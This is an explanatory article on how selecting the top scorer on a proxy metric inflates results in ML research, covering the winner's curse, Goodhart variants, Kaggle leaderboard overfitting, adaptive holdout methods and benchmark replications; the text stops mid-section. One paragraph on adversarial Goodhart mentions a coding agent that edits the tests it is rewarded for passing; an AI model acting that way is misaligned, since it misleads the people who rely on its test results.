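# Selecting winners on a proxy metric in machine learning research: over-optimisation and its cost in compute

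## Why the best score overstates the winner

Machine learning research proceeds largely by trial and selection. A researcher who wants a better image classifier can seldom predict which design will do best, so they train many candidates, which may differ in architecture, in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training starts), or only in the random numbers used to start training. They score every candidate on the same measure, report or deploy the top scorer, and discard the rest. Competition entrants, automatic tuning software and, more recently, AI agents that test their own code changes all use some version of this process. The simplest version is best-of-N, in which the researcher produces N candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score.

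The winner's score tends to be too high because a high score comes partly from merit and partly from luck, and a search that keeps only the highest score selects for both. This can happen even when nobody cheats and the scoring is fair to each candidate taken alone.

Practitioners usually divide their data into training, validation and test sets. A model learns from the training set. Because it may have memorised those examples, researchers compare candidates on the separate validation set. The test set is for judging the final choice, ideally once. Research groups often check it many times and use it to choose between candidates, which makes it a second validation set. An unbiased estimate of the winner's quality needs held-out data, which no step of the search has used.

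The score is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a true objective such as accuracy on all the images the classifier will be used on, or what users prefer. It can be inaccurate because a validation set is a finite sample, so accuracy on it differs randomly from accuracy in general. It can also measure the wrong thing, and then more data of the same kind does not help. Sampling noise is the easier of the two problems to analyse exactly.

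### How much of the lead is luck

Suppose that the true quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution with standard deviation t, and that scoring adds to each candidate an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). Write e(N) for the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On average the winner's score lies

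e(N) · √(t² + s²)

above the mean of the pool.

Only part of that lead is real. For normal variables, the best estimate of a candidate's true quality is the pool mean plus a fixed fraction of the candidate's lead over that mean. The fraction is t²/(t² + s²), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. It applies to the winner as to anyone else, since with independent errors the other scores add no information about the winner's own quality. Multiplying the expected lead by this fraction gives the winner's expected true quality above the pool mean,

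e(N) · t²/√(t² + s²),

and the remainder, e(N) · s²/√(t² + s²), is the score inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same result for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They point out that it is the breeder's equation, with which geneticists predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will show up in the offspring.

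There is no simple exact formula for e(N), but good numerical values exist. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. For 1,000 draws, the approximation (0.2069 · ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24. As the double logarithm shows, the expected maximum keeps growing with N, but extremely slowly.

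If a pool has a t of 0.4 and an s of 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and on average 64% of any lead is real. Sampling alone produces an error of about 0.3 points for a classifier that gets 90% of 10,000 validation images right.

| Candidates | e(N) | Winner's score above the mean | Winner's true quality above the mean | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
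| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.69 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 takes ten times the compute and raises the winner's true quality by 0.23 points. Its score rises by 0.37, so a researcher who looks only at the score will overestimate the benefit of the extra search. The money could instead go towards better measurement. With a validation set four times as large, s falls to 0.15, the true quality of the best-scoring of 100 candidates is 0.94 points above the mean, and its score is inflated by only 0.13. This true gain is smaller than that from 900 more training runs, but it may be far cheaper, and the reported score is nearly right.

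How much the best score overstates the winner depends on the ratio of t to s, and at one extreme the search finds almost no real improvement. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, changing only the random seed. At the full training length, test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. By Jordan's estimate, the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set. Under the formula, choosing the best of 100 seeds would then raise the test score by about 0.38 points and true accuracy by about 0.02. Jordan also studied fine-tuning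 of the language model BERT. Reruns of the large version differed in real quality, so keeping the best of several made sense, but for the smaller version it amounted to overfitting the validation set.

Benchmarks for language models show a similar dependence. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) measured how widely different models' scores spread out on a benchmark (signal) and how much one model's score varies between the last checkpoints of its training (noise). These are rough counterparts of t and s. The paper then measured how often small models trained on 25 different text collections ranked the collections in the same order as larger models did. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed, and neither quantity predicted this well alone.

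The formula also held up when Hu and Tang tested it directly. They selected the best of each batch of rewritten instructions on a small set of items, then measured its lead again on other items. Across nine settings, the formula's prediction of the share of the lead that would remain was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 16 scoring items, that share ranged from 1% to 51%. The normal model predicted too large a share where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, so its predictions are best treated as approximate.

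### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse. When many bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated it. In an experiment that Thaler (1988) recounts, subjects made sealed bids for jars worth $8 each. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

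In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) applied the argument about many bidders to one decision-maker with many options, such as a researcher with a table of validation scores. If the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, its actual value is on average lower than that estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. For three options of equal value, each estimated with a normal error of standard deviation 1, the average gap is 0.85, which is e(3). The result does not require normal errors. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages, and relates it to overfitting.

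The usual correction is Bayesian shrinkage, which in the example above means multiplying the winner's lead by 0.64 before reporting it. Hu and Tang tried this with fractions estimated from the loops' own records. With 16 scoring items, the winners' raw leads overstated the true leads by 5.0 points on average. After shrinking, the average was within 0.6 points of the truth. If all candidates' scores are equally noisy, though, shrinking doesn't change their order, so the same candidate still wins.

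### What correlation between candidates changes

The derivation assumes that each candidate's error is independent of the other candidates' errors and of its own quality. Scoring all candidates on the same validation set violates this assumption. If the set contains easy images, for example, all the scores rise together. This shared error changes the scores but not which candidate wins. It drops out of the selection in Hu and Tang's version of the derivation, leaving only the error specific to each candidate. If the candidates in the worked example share half of their error variance, the true gain from picking the best of 100 rises from 0.80 to 0.89 points, and the inflation due to selection falls from 0.45 to 0.25.

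Similarity in true quality has the opposite effect. A hundred small variations on one recipe share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the relevant t is the spread in true quality within the pool, which may be much smaller than the spread among all the designs someone could have tried. If the candidates share half of their variance in quality, with the errors again independent, the true gain drops to 0.49 points and the inflation rises to 0.55, while the compute used stays the same.

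Adaptive search, in which earlier scores steer the choice of later candidates, breaks independence more thoroughly, and needs bounds of its own.

### When more search does harm

In the basic model, the winner's expected true gain is a positive constant times e(N), which never falls as N grows. More search can waste a great deal of compute, but it cannot make the winner worse on average. Noise and a long search are therefore not enough on their own to lower expected quality, though people often describe over-optimisation as if they were.

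Unequal noise alone can make the winner's true quality fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that in the worked example one candidate in every hundred has an error of 1.2 points instead of 0.3, perhaps because a shortcut in the pipeline scored it on a sixteenth of the validation data. These noisy candidates are as good as the others on average. The winner's true quality is about 0.7 points above the mean with 100 candidates, about 0.5 with 1,000 and about 0.3 with 10,000, because by then a noisy candidate nearly always has the top score. Here the Bayesian correction changes which candidate is chosen as well as the quality reported for it. A researcher who knew which scores were noisy would keep 64% of an ordinary candidate's lead over the mean and 10% of a noisy one's, and choosing by the corrected scores would remove the decline.

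El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavy-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are much more common than under a normal curve, can have the same effect even without unequal treatment. This matters most for learned reward models.

A third route is an error that is negatively correlated with quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows quality and error to depend on each other. If both are normal and quality varies more than the error, true quality keeps rising as selection tightens, even though the correlation between score and quality among the very top candidates fades to zero. The paper calls this case benign. In its formula, the winner's true quality grows in proportion to the score multiplied by (t² + c)/(t² + s² + 2c), where t² and s² are the variances of quality and error and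 c is their covariance. This factor is negative when c is below −t², and tighter selection then lowers true quality. That requires a rather bad metric, since the error must vary more than quality does.

Neth gives a small example of such a metric in *Against Proxy Optimization*. True value is the sum of two goods x and y, resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy from x = 3, y = 3 leads to about x = 4.25, y = 0, which lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from x = 2, y = 2, the same procedure raises true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Neth argues that the damage depends on how much of the neglected good there was to lose. A search that gains accuracy by giving up speed or robustness fits this pattern, and no amount of validation data would reveal the loss.

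The guarantee also covers only a choice from a given pool. Many automated systems instead compare each new proposal with the current version and adopt whichever scores higher. Hu and Tang analyse the case where all proposals are equally harmful and noise makes some of them look like improvements. In each round, the system has some probability of adopting a harmful change, so true performance drifts down even though every adopted change scored higher than the version it replaced. Ordinary noise can therefore cause a decline if the alternatives are worse than the current version. There is little evidence that this happens in practice. In the one setting where Hu and Tang's exploratory runs had shown such a loss, their pre-registered repetition ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, with a standard error of 0.7.

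### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This slogan is so broad that it covers nearly everything above but explains little of it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the effect.

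Regressional Goodhart is the effect described by the basic model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. Picking the best of many random seeds on CIFAR-10 is an almost pure case. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) ranks it as the easiest of the four types of Goodhart effect to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes".

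In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen when a model is too simple, such as a low-degree polynomial that fits well where the data lie. A tuning program might fit such a curve to the accuracies it has seen at moderate learning rates, then choose the rate at which the curve peaks. If that rate is far outside the range tried so far, training may diverge. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

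Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and the effect does not carry over to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a machine learning example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model (a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer) may learn to score length itself. Increasing the reward then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions, not for selection among existing candidates. The 2022 paper uses it more loosely, as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart, and expects the two to look alike in its experiments. The looser definition seems more useful for best-of-N, where the researcher only selects.

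Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals, knows about the metric and acts on that knowledge. Examples include a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and edits the tests, and a company that tailors its entry to a public ranking. The arithmetic of independent errors doesn't apply here, because the error comes from the agent's efforts to score well rather than from chance.

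### Three outcomes, and when discarded compute is wasted

When the best score overstates the winner, the search may have failed in three different ways, each of which requires different evidence to detect. *Score inflation* is the gap between the winner's proxy score and its true performance, and measuring it requires held-out data only for the winner. A *false winner* ranks first on the proxy but not on the true objective, so identifying one requires held-out scores for the losers too. *Falling true performance* means that longer searches choose candidates that perform worse on the true objective. Detecting it requires comparing held-out results at several search budgets.

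The winner's score is often inflated even when the winner is the best candidate, and a false winner often makes little difference. In the worked example, score and true quality correlate at 0.8. With two candidates, the one that scores higher is the better model about 80% of the time. With 100, according to the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation would have to be about 0.91 for the top scorer to have an even chance of being the best. The winner in the example is therefore probably a false one. The average loss in true quality is small, since a search with perfect measurement would have found a candidate 1.00 points above the mean and the noisy search found one at 0.80. For randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly distinguishes the overstated value of the winner from the regret over not having chosen the best option, and shows that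 the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about.

Expected disappointment can be largest when the choice makes no difference. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse, give figures for three options with increasing gaps between their true values. When the true values are equal, any choice is as good as another, but the expected disappointment is at its highest, 0.85. At a gap of one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) At a gap of three standard deviations, the choice is right 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07.

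A discarded run can still have been a good use of compute. The 0.80 points in the example exist only because there were 99 other candidates to compare with. A discarded run is wasted if the expected winner would have been at least as good without it and nobody used anything learned from it. Rerunning a converged CIFAR-10 training in the hope of a better model comes very close to meeting both conditions. Jordan's 240,000 networks, trained across four training lengths, yielded no better classifier either, but they were not wasted because Jordan wanted to study the variation between them.

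Many runs do improve true accuracy, but only slightly for the compute they use. If each candidate in the example takes one GPU-hour (one graphics processor working for an hour), the first 100 use about 125 GPU-hours per point of true accuracy gained, the next 900 about 3,800, and the 9,000 after that about 46,000. Whether the later runs are wasteful in the everyday sense depends on how much a tenth of a point is worth to whoever pays for them, and on whether a larger validation set or a more varied pool of candidates would have achieved the same gain with less compute.

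## Kaggle competitions and the limits of a public leaderboard

Kaggle, an online platform founded in 2010, hosts competitions in which many teams work on the same prediction task and the best score wins. Entrants receive a training set with labels and a test set without them, and they submit predicted labels for the whole test set. Kaggle keeps the true labels and splits them, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. It scores each submission on the public part immediately, and a public leaderboard ranks the teams by their best result. Scores on the private part stay hidden until the deadline, when Kaggle uses them to award the prizes. Kaggle also limits how many submissions a team can make per day, and only two per team count at the end. According to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, the team can choose these two, or Kaggle takes those with the best public scores.

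A competition is a large winner-takes-all search. Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest drew 1,830 submissions from 200 teams, and the most popular contests draw tens of thousands of submissions. The studies of these contests count submissions, not GPU-hours, and teams also train models they never submit. The search is also adaptive, because a team sees one model's score before it builds the next.

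*Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes a contestant who scheduled a job to submit slightly altered versions of the same solution five times a day, the platform's limit, until one scored unusually high by chance. The contestant finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one.

Scoring on the private labels exposed this false winner because no entrant had received feedback from them. The prize still goes to the best of many private scores, so the winning score is still slightly inflated, but private scoring removes the effect of feedback, which can be far larger.

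### How fast feedback wears out a test set

Suppose that entrants make k submissions and that the public part has n items. If they fix all k submissions before seeing any score, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, applies to each one separately. The chance that a submission's public accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that any of the k misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives

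ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n),

which is of order √(log k / n). With 4,000 public items and 700 submissions, all the public scores are within 3.6 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. A hundred times as many submissions would only widen the margin to 4.3 points.

This argument fails when entrants see their scores, because a submission that depends on earlier scores also depends on the public labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) repairs it by listing every submission that the entrant could make. Accuracy on n items can take only n + 1 values, and each value can lead to a different next submission. The possible submissions therefore form a tree with n + 1 branches at each step and fewer than (n + 1)ᵏ submissions in total. The list is fixed before anyone draws the test data, so the earlier bound still applies, but the logarithm of the list's length is now about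 k·log n. The worst-case error rises to order √(k/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

If the submissions are fixed in advance, the test set size n need only grow with log k to keep the error constant across k submissions. When entrants use leaderboard feedback to choose their submissions, n may have to grow in proportion to k, which is no better than collecting a fresh test set for every submission.

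### A majority vote of random guesses

An entrant can reach this worst case without training a model or even looking at the data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the following attack for a task with two classes:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists whose public accuracy is above one half.
3. Submit a final list that gives each item the label chosen by most of the lists kept.

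A random list has an expected public accuracy of one half, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). About half the lists land above the middle, and a normal variable that lands above its mean does so by √(2/π) standard deviations on average. The lists kept are therefore right on a fraction 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) of the public items, which is 50.6% for n = 4,000. That is a tiny advantage, but each public item receives about k/2 nearly independent votes that all have it. The majority is right with probability of about

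Φ(√(k / πn)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For k = 700 and n = 4,000, this comes to 59%. On the private items the votes carry no information, so the final list is right half the time.

For small k/n the formula is close to 1/2 + 0.225·√(k/n), which grows at the same rate as in Blum and Hardt's theorem. Their simulation used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public. The public score of the final list improved rapidly with the number of submissions, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

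Plain best-of-N would inflate the score by only 2.5 points, since the best of 700 random lists would have a public accuracy of about 52.5%. The vote uses the same scores and inflates the result by more than 9 points. With 7,000 lists, the vote would reach 77%. Only the final submission uses any feedback, so the attack needs just one round of adaptation. It is a form of boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Having only two classes favours the attacker, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines why tasks with more classes are safer.

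At the time, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, but this was too fine to stop the attack, which works as long as the error in each reported score is below about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. The limit on submissions helped more, because 700 submissions take 20 weeks at five a day.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt noticed that a leaderboard only has to show how good the best submission so far is. Their algorithm, the Ladder, therefore reveals less about each submission. The organiser chooses a step size η and stores the best accuracy released so far. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its public accuracy. If this exceeds the stored value by more than η, the organiser rounds it to a multiple of η, releases it and stores it as the new best. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again and learns only that the submission didn't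 clearly improve on it.

Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most about 1/η releases, however many submissions arrive. The whole history of feedback depends only on which submissions triggered a release and which values were released. That leaves roughly (k/η)^(1/η) possible histories instead of (n + 1)ᵏ, so the logarithm of the number of histories grows with log k instead of k. A smaller η makes the displayed score more precise but allows more releases. The value of η that best balances these effects gives an error of order (log k / n)^(1/3).

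However, halving the Ladder's guaranteed error takes about eight times as many public labels (n), compared with four times as many when the submissions are fixed in advance. No leaderboard can beat an error of order √(log k / n), which leaves a gap between the Ladder's guarantee and what might be possible. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed this gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4), so halving it takes a little under six times as many labels.

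A fixed step size is awkward in practice, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. They tested it with a modified voting attack that used only the random submissions that had set a new best score. Such submissions become rare as the best score rises (about log k in k random tries), and the attack gained no more than k random submissions would by luck.

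Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to the Photo Quality contest through the Ladder. This changed the positions of only two of the top ten entries on the private leaderboard, which swapped places, and three on the public one. They also compared the original public leader with the next nine submissions on the private data, and only the eighth and ninth differed from it significantly after correction for multiple tests. When entries are this close, the winner is quite likely not the best one even without any overfitting, though the loss in true quality would be small.

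*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small. Entrants can also open several accounts, each with its own best score to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

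Adding noise to feedback also limits what it reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, borrowed this method from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. If no answer depends much on any single test item, an analyst who sees only the answers cannot fit the items closely. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces the test set size needed for k adaptive questions from order k to about √k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better when the questions are unrestricted, and the Ladder avoids this limit only because it answers a narrower question.

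The same group turned the idea into a practical tool, the reusable holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, Thresholdout compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout data. If they agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value, and the analyst learns only that the two were close. If they disagree, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget, so almost all of the budget goes to queries that overfit the training data. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out.

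Their experiment imitated a common way of choosing input variables. Each of the two data sets had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes, and the labels were coin flips. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout set, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though the accuracy it reported was off by up to 4 points because of the tolerance chosen. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier through Thresholdout.

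### What happened in 120 real competitions

In their paper on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a holdout set causes overfitting, writing that comparing public and private leaderboard scores "frequently reveals significant overfitting". Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) checked this systematically in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little overfitting.

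"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" covers 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, and uses the gap between a submission's public and private scores to estimate overfitting. For the 34 contests scored by accuracy, it examines the gaps for all submissions and then for the top 10% by public score. Finally, it tests whether the gaps are larger than a random division of the test items would produce.

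Across all submissions, private accuracy rose with public accuracy in nearly every contest. Average gaps between the two of −2 to +2 points were spread roughly evenly around zero, as chance alone would predict. The top 10% of submissions showed more variation. In two of the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, their public and private scores differed by about 1 point. The public score was higher in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge and lower in the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge.

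The speech contest was far from the worst case. It had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. With that many submissions on a two-class task, a single attacker could have raised the public accuracy of coin flips to about 94%, or 44 points above chance. The contest's submissions came from many teams, so the comparison is unfair in some respects, but the difference between 1 point in the contest and 44 in the worst case is too large for such details to matter much.

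Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of adaptation in their most sensitive test. They calculated how often a random split of each submission's errors would give a gap as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were more common than expected by chance in most of the curves they plotted for the four largest accuracy contests. These gaps were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as mild overfitting would produce. However, the test exaggerates the problem because it treats similar submissions as independent. With nearly 200,000 test items, as in the Allstate contest, it also detects differences too small to matter.

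Five accuracy contests had much larger average gaps, but none is a clear case of overfitting through feedback. In one, the public and private parts did not come from the same distribution. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of only 90 items, and two had private sets of only 209 and 100. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum, but warn that a reliable rule would need broader study. They had only aggregate scores for the 86 contests that used other measures, so that analysis is more qualitative, but its overall findings were similar.

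Some well-known evaluations fall far below that minimum. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks by 2024. Even if all 10,000 submissions had been fixed in advance, the Hoeffding bound would guarantee that the scores were accurate only to within 25 percentage points.

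*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), by contrast, plots public and private scores over time and concludes that entrants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. But half of the contests it shows were picked for having the largest average gaps between the two scores, so they are a poor guide to the typical contest. The survey of 120 contests is more convincing on how common the problem is.

That survey measures score inflation but not false winners, because Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out changes in rank, which noise alone can cause among close competitors. It also cannot detect a flaw that the public and private data share. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of them Kaggle staff, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that they were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting there was, and they regard leakage as the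 more serious danger. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, for example, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the file timestamps revealed the labels. A model that exploits such a leak can score misleadingly well on both the public and private data, so comparing the two scores would not expose the problem.

The survey's finding that so many submissions did so little harm fits an explanation Blum and Hardt had already suggested. An entrant who uses the leaderboard only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder's rule. Similarity between entries probably helps too. The best Photo Quality submissions failed on roughly the same items, so chance affected their scores in largely similar ways. Earlier replications of two image benchmarks had also found that rankings held up despite years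 of reuse.

### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder explanation assumes a single ranking. Language models are now scored on many tasks, and users who care about different tasks will disagree about which model leads. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens to the guarantee when a leaderboard has to serve all these users.

Three models, submitted in order, might have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1. The third is no improvement under equal weights, but it is the best for a user who cares only about the second task. Each new model sets a record under some user's weighting, so each one triggers a release of information. The number of successive models that can each set a record by a clear margin can grow exponentially with the number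 of criteria, so about log k criteria are enough for all k submissions to set a record.

Allouah and Duchi proved that, for a fixed number of criteria, the best possible leaderboard needs a test set of order log k, as with a single score. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k, it needs a test set of order √k. This is the size needed to answer k unrestricted adaptive questions, so tracking only the best model no longer reduces the amount of test data required. The result holds even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately the best and users fix their weightings in advance. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the number of criteria must be of order k, rather than log k, before the leaderboard needs a test set this large.

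They also built an attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. It uses two real models that tend to fail on different prompts. Each candidate is a router that sends every prompt to one of the two models, chosen by a coin flip fixed in advance. Since the archive already holds both models' scores on every prompt, the attacker can evaluate tens of thousands of routers without running a model. The final router takes a majority vote of selected earlier routers, as in the attack with random labels.

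The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if that score set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it showed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused data but not on the held-out data. The rates are shares of 250 random divisions of the data.

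| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | | 95% | 49% |

On HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard released the scores of 1,018 random routers on average under the Pareto rule and about two under the scalar rule. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never set a new overall record, which explains the rate of 1%. The extra feedback did not produce better routers. On HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank on held-out data was 5.67 with Pareto feedback and 5.68 with scalar feedback. No final router ranked first on held-out data in any trial on any benchmark.

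Requiring a clear improvement before each release lowers the false-winner rate. With a margin of 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 67% under Pareto feedback and 8% under scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced it further but can hide real progress. Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which accepts a new set of scores only if it clearly improves on the earlier ones under some weighting. It also adds noise to what it releases. In theory, it keeps the dependence on k logarithmic when there are few criteria.

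Allouah and Duchi present the attack as proof of a vulnerability and leave open how often it arises in ordinary development. Developers don't normally submit thousands of random routers. The attacks also used between 10 and 31 submissions per reused example, while the highest figure among the four largest accuracy contests in the 2019 survey was about eight per public example. However, the contests in that survey each ranked entrants on a single score, so its reassuring results don't necessarily apply to benchmarks with many scores. Finding out how often the problem occurs in practice would require tracing which comparisons guided the development of later models and then testing those models on fresh data.

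## ImageNet and CIFAR-10: test sets reused for years

Academic benchmarks have no closing date, unlike Kaggle contests, which end with a ranking on private labels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and anyone can download its 10,000 test images with their labels. ImageNet, which was central to advances in image recognition during the 2010s, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Most researchers develop and compare their models on its 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as its test set.

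*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and each paper can involve many unpublished evaluations. Because the evaluations (k) outnumber the test images (n), the worst-case error bound for adaptive search, which is of order √(k/n), allows an error of any size. The conventional view was that years of tuning against the same images had inflated the published accuracies, especially those of the latest models.

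### Rebuilding the test sets

To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, made a new test set by the original procedure. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords, which still contained many suitable unused pictures. Recht's team traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords per class, which cover over 95% of the data set. One author took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused pictures, and a second removed the unclear ones. The team then sampled about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier until the set was complete, so the choice of images could not depend on how well the models classified them.

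The same team extended the work to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They collected photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark those that showed a given class. Each grid of 48 pictures also contained a few original validation images, so the team could measure how often workers accepted the originals and choose 10,000 new images with similar acceptance rates. They scored a wide range of published models on the old and new sets, using the published weights where possible.

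| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
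| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. By the more lenient measure that counts a model as right if the true class is among its top five guesses, the best ImageNet model lost about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and the old scores predicted the new ones almost linearly:

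new accuracy ≈ 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

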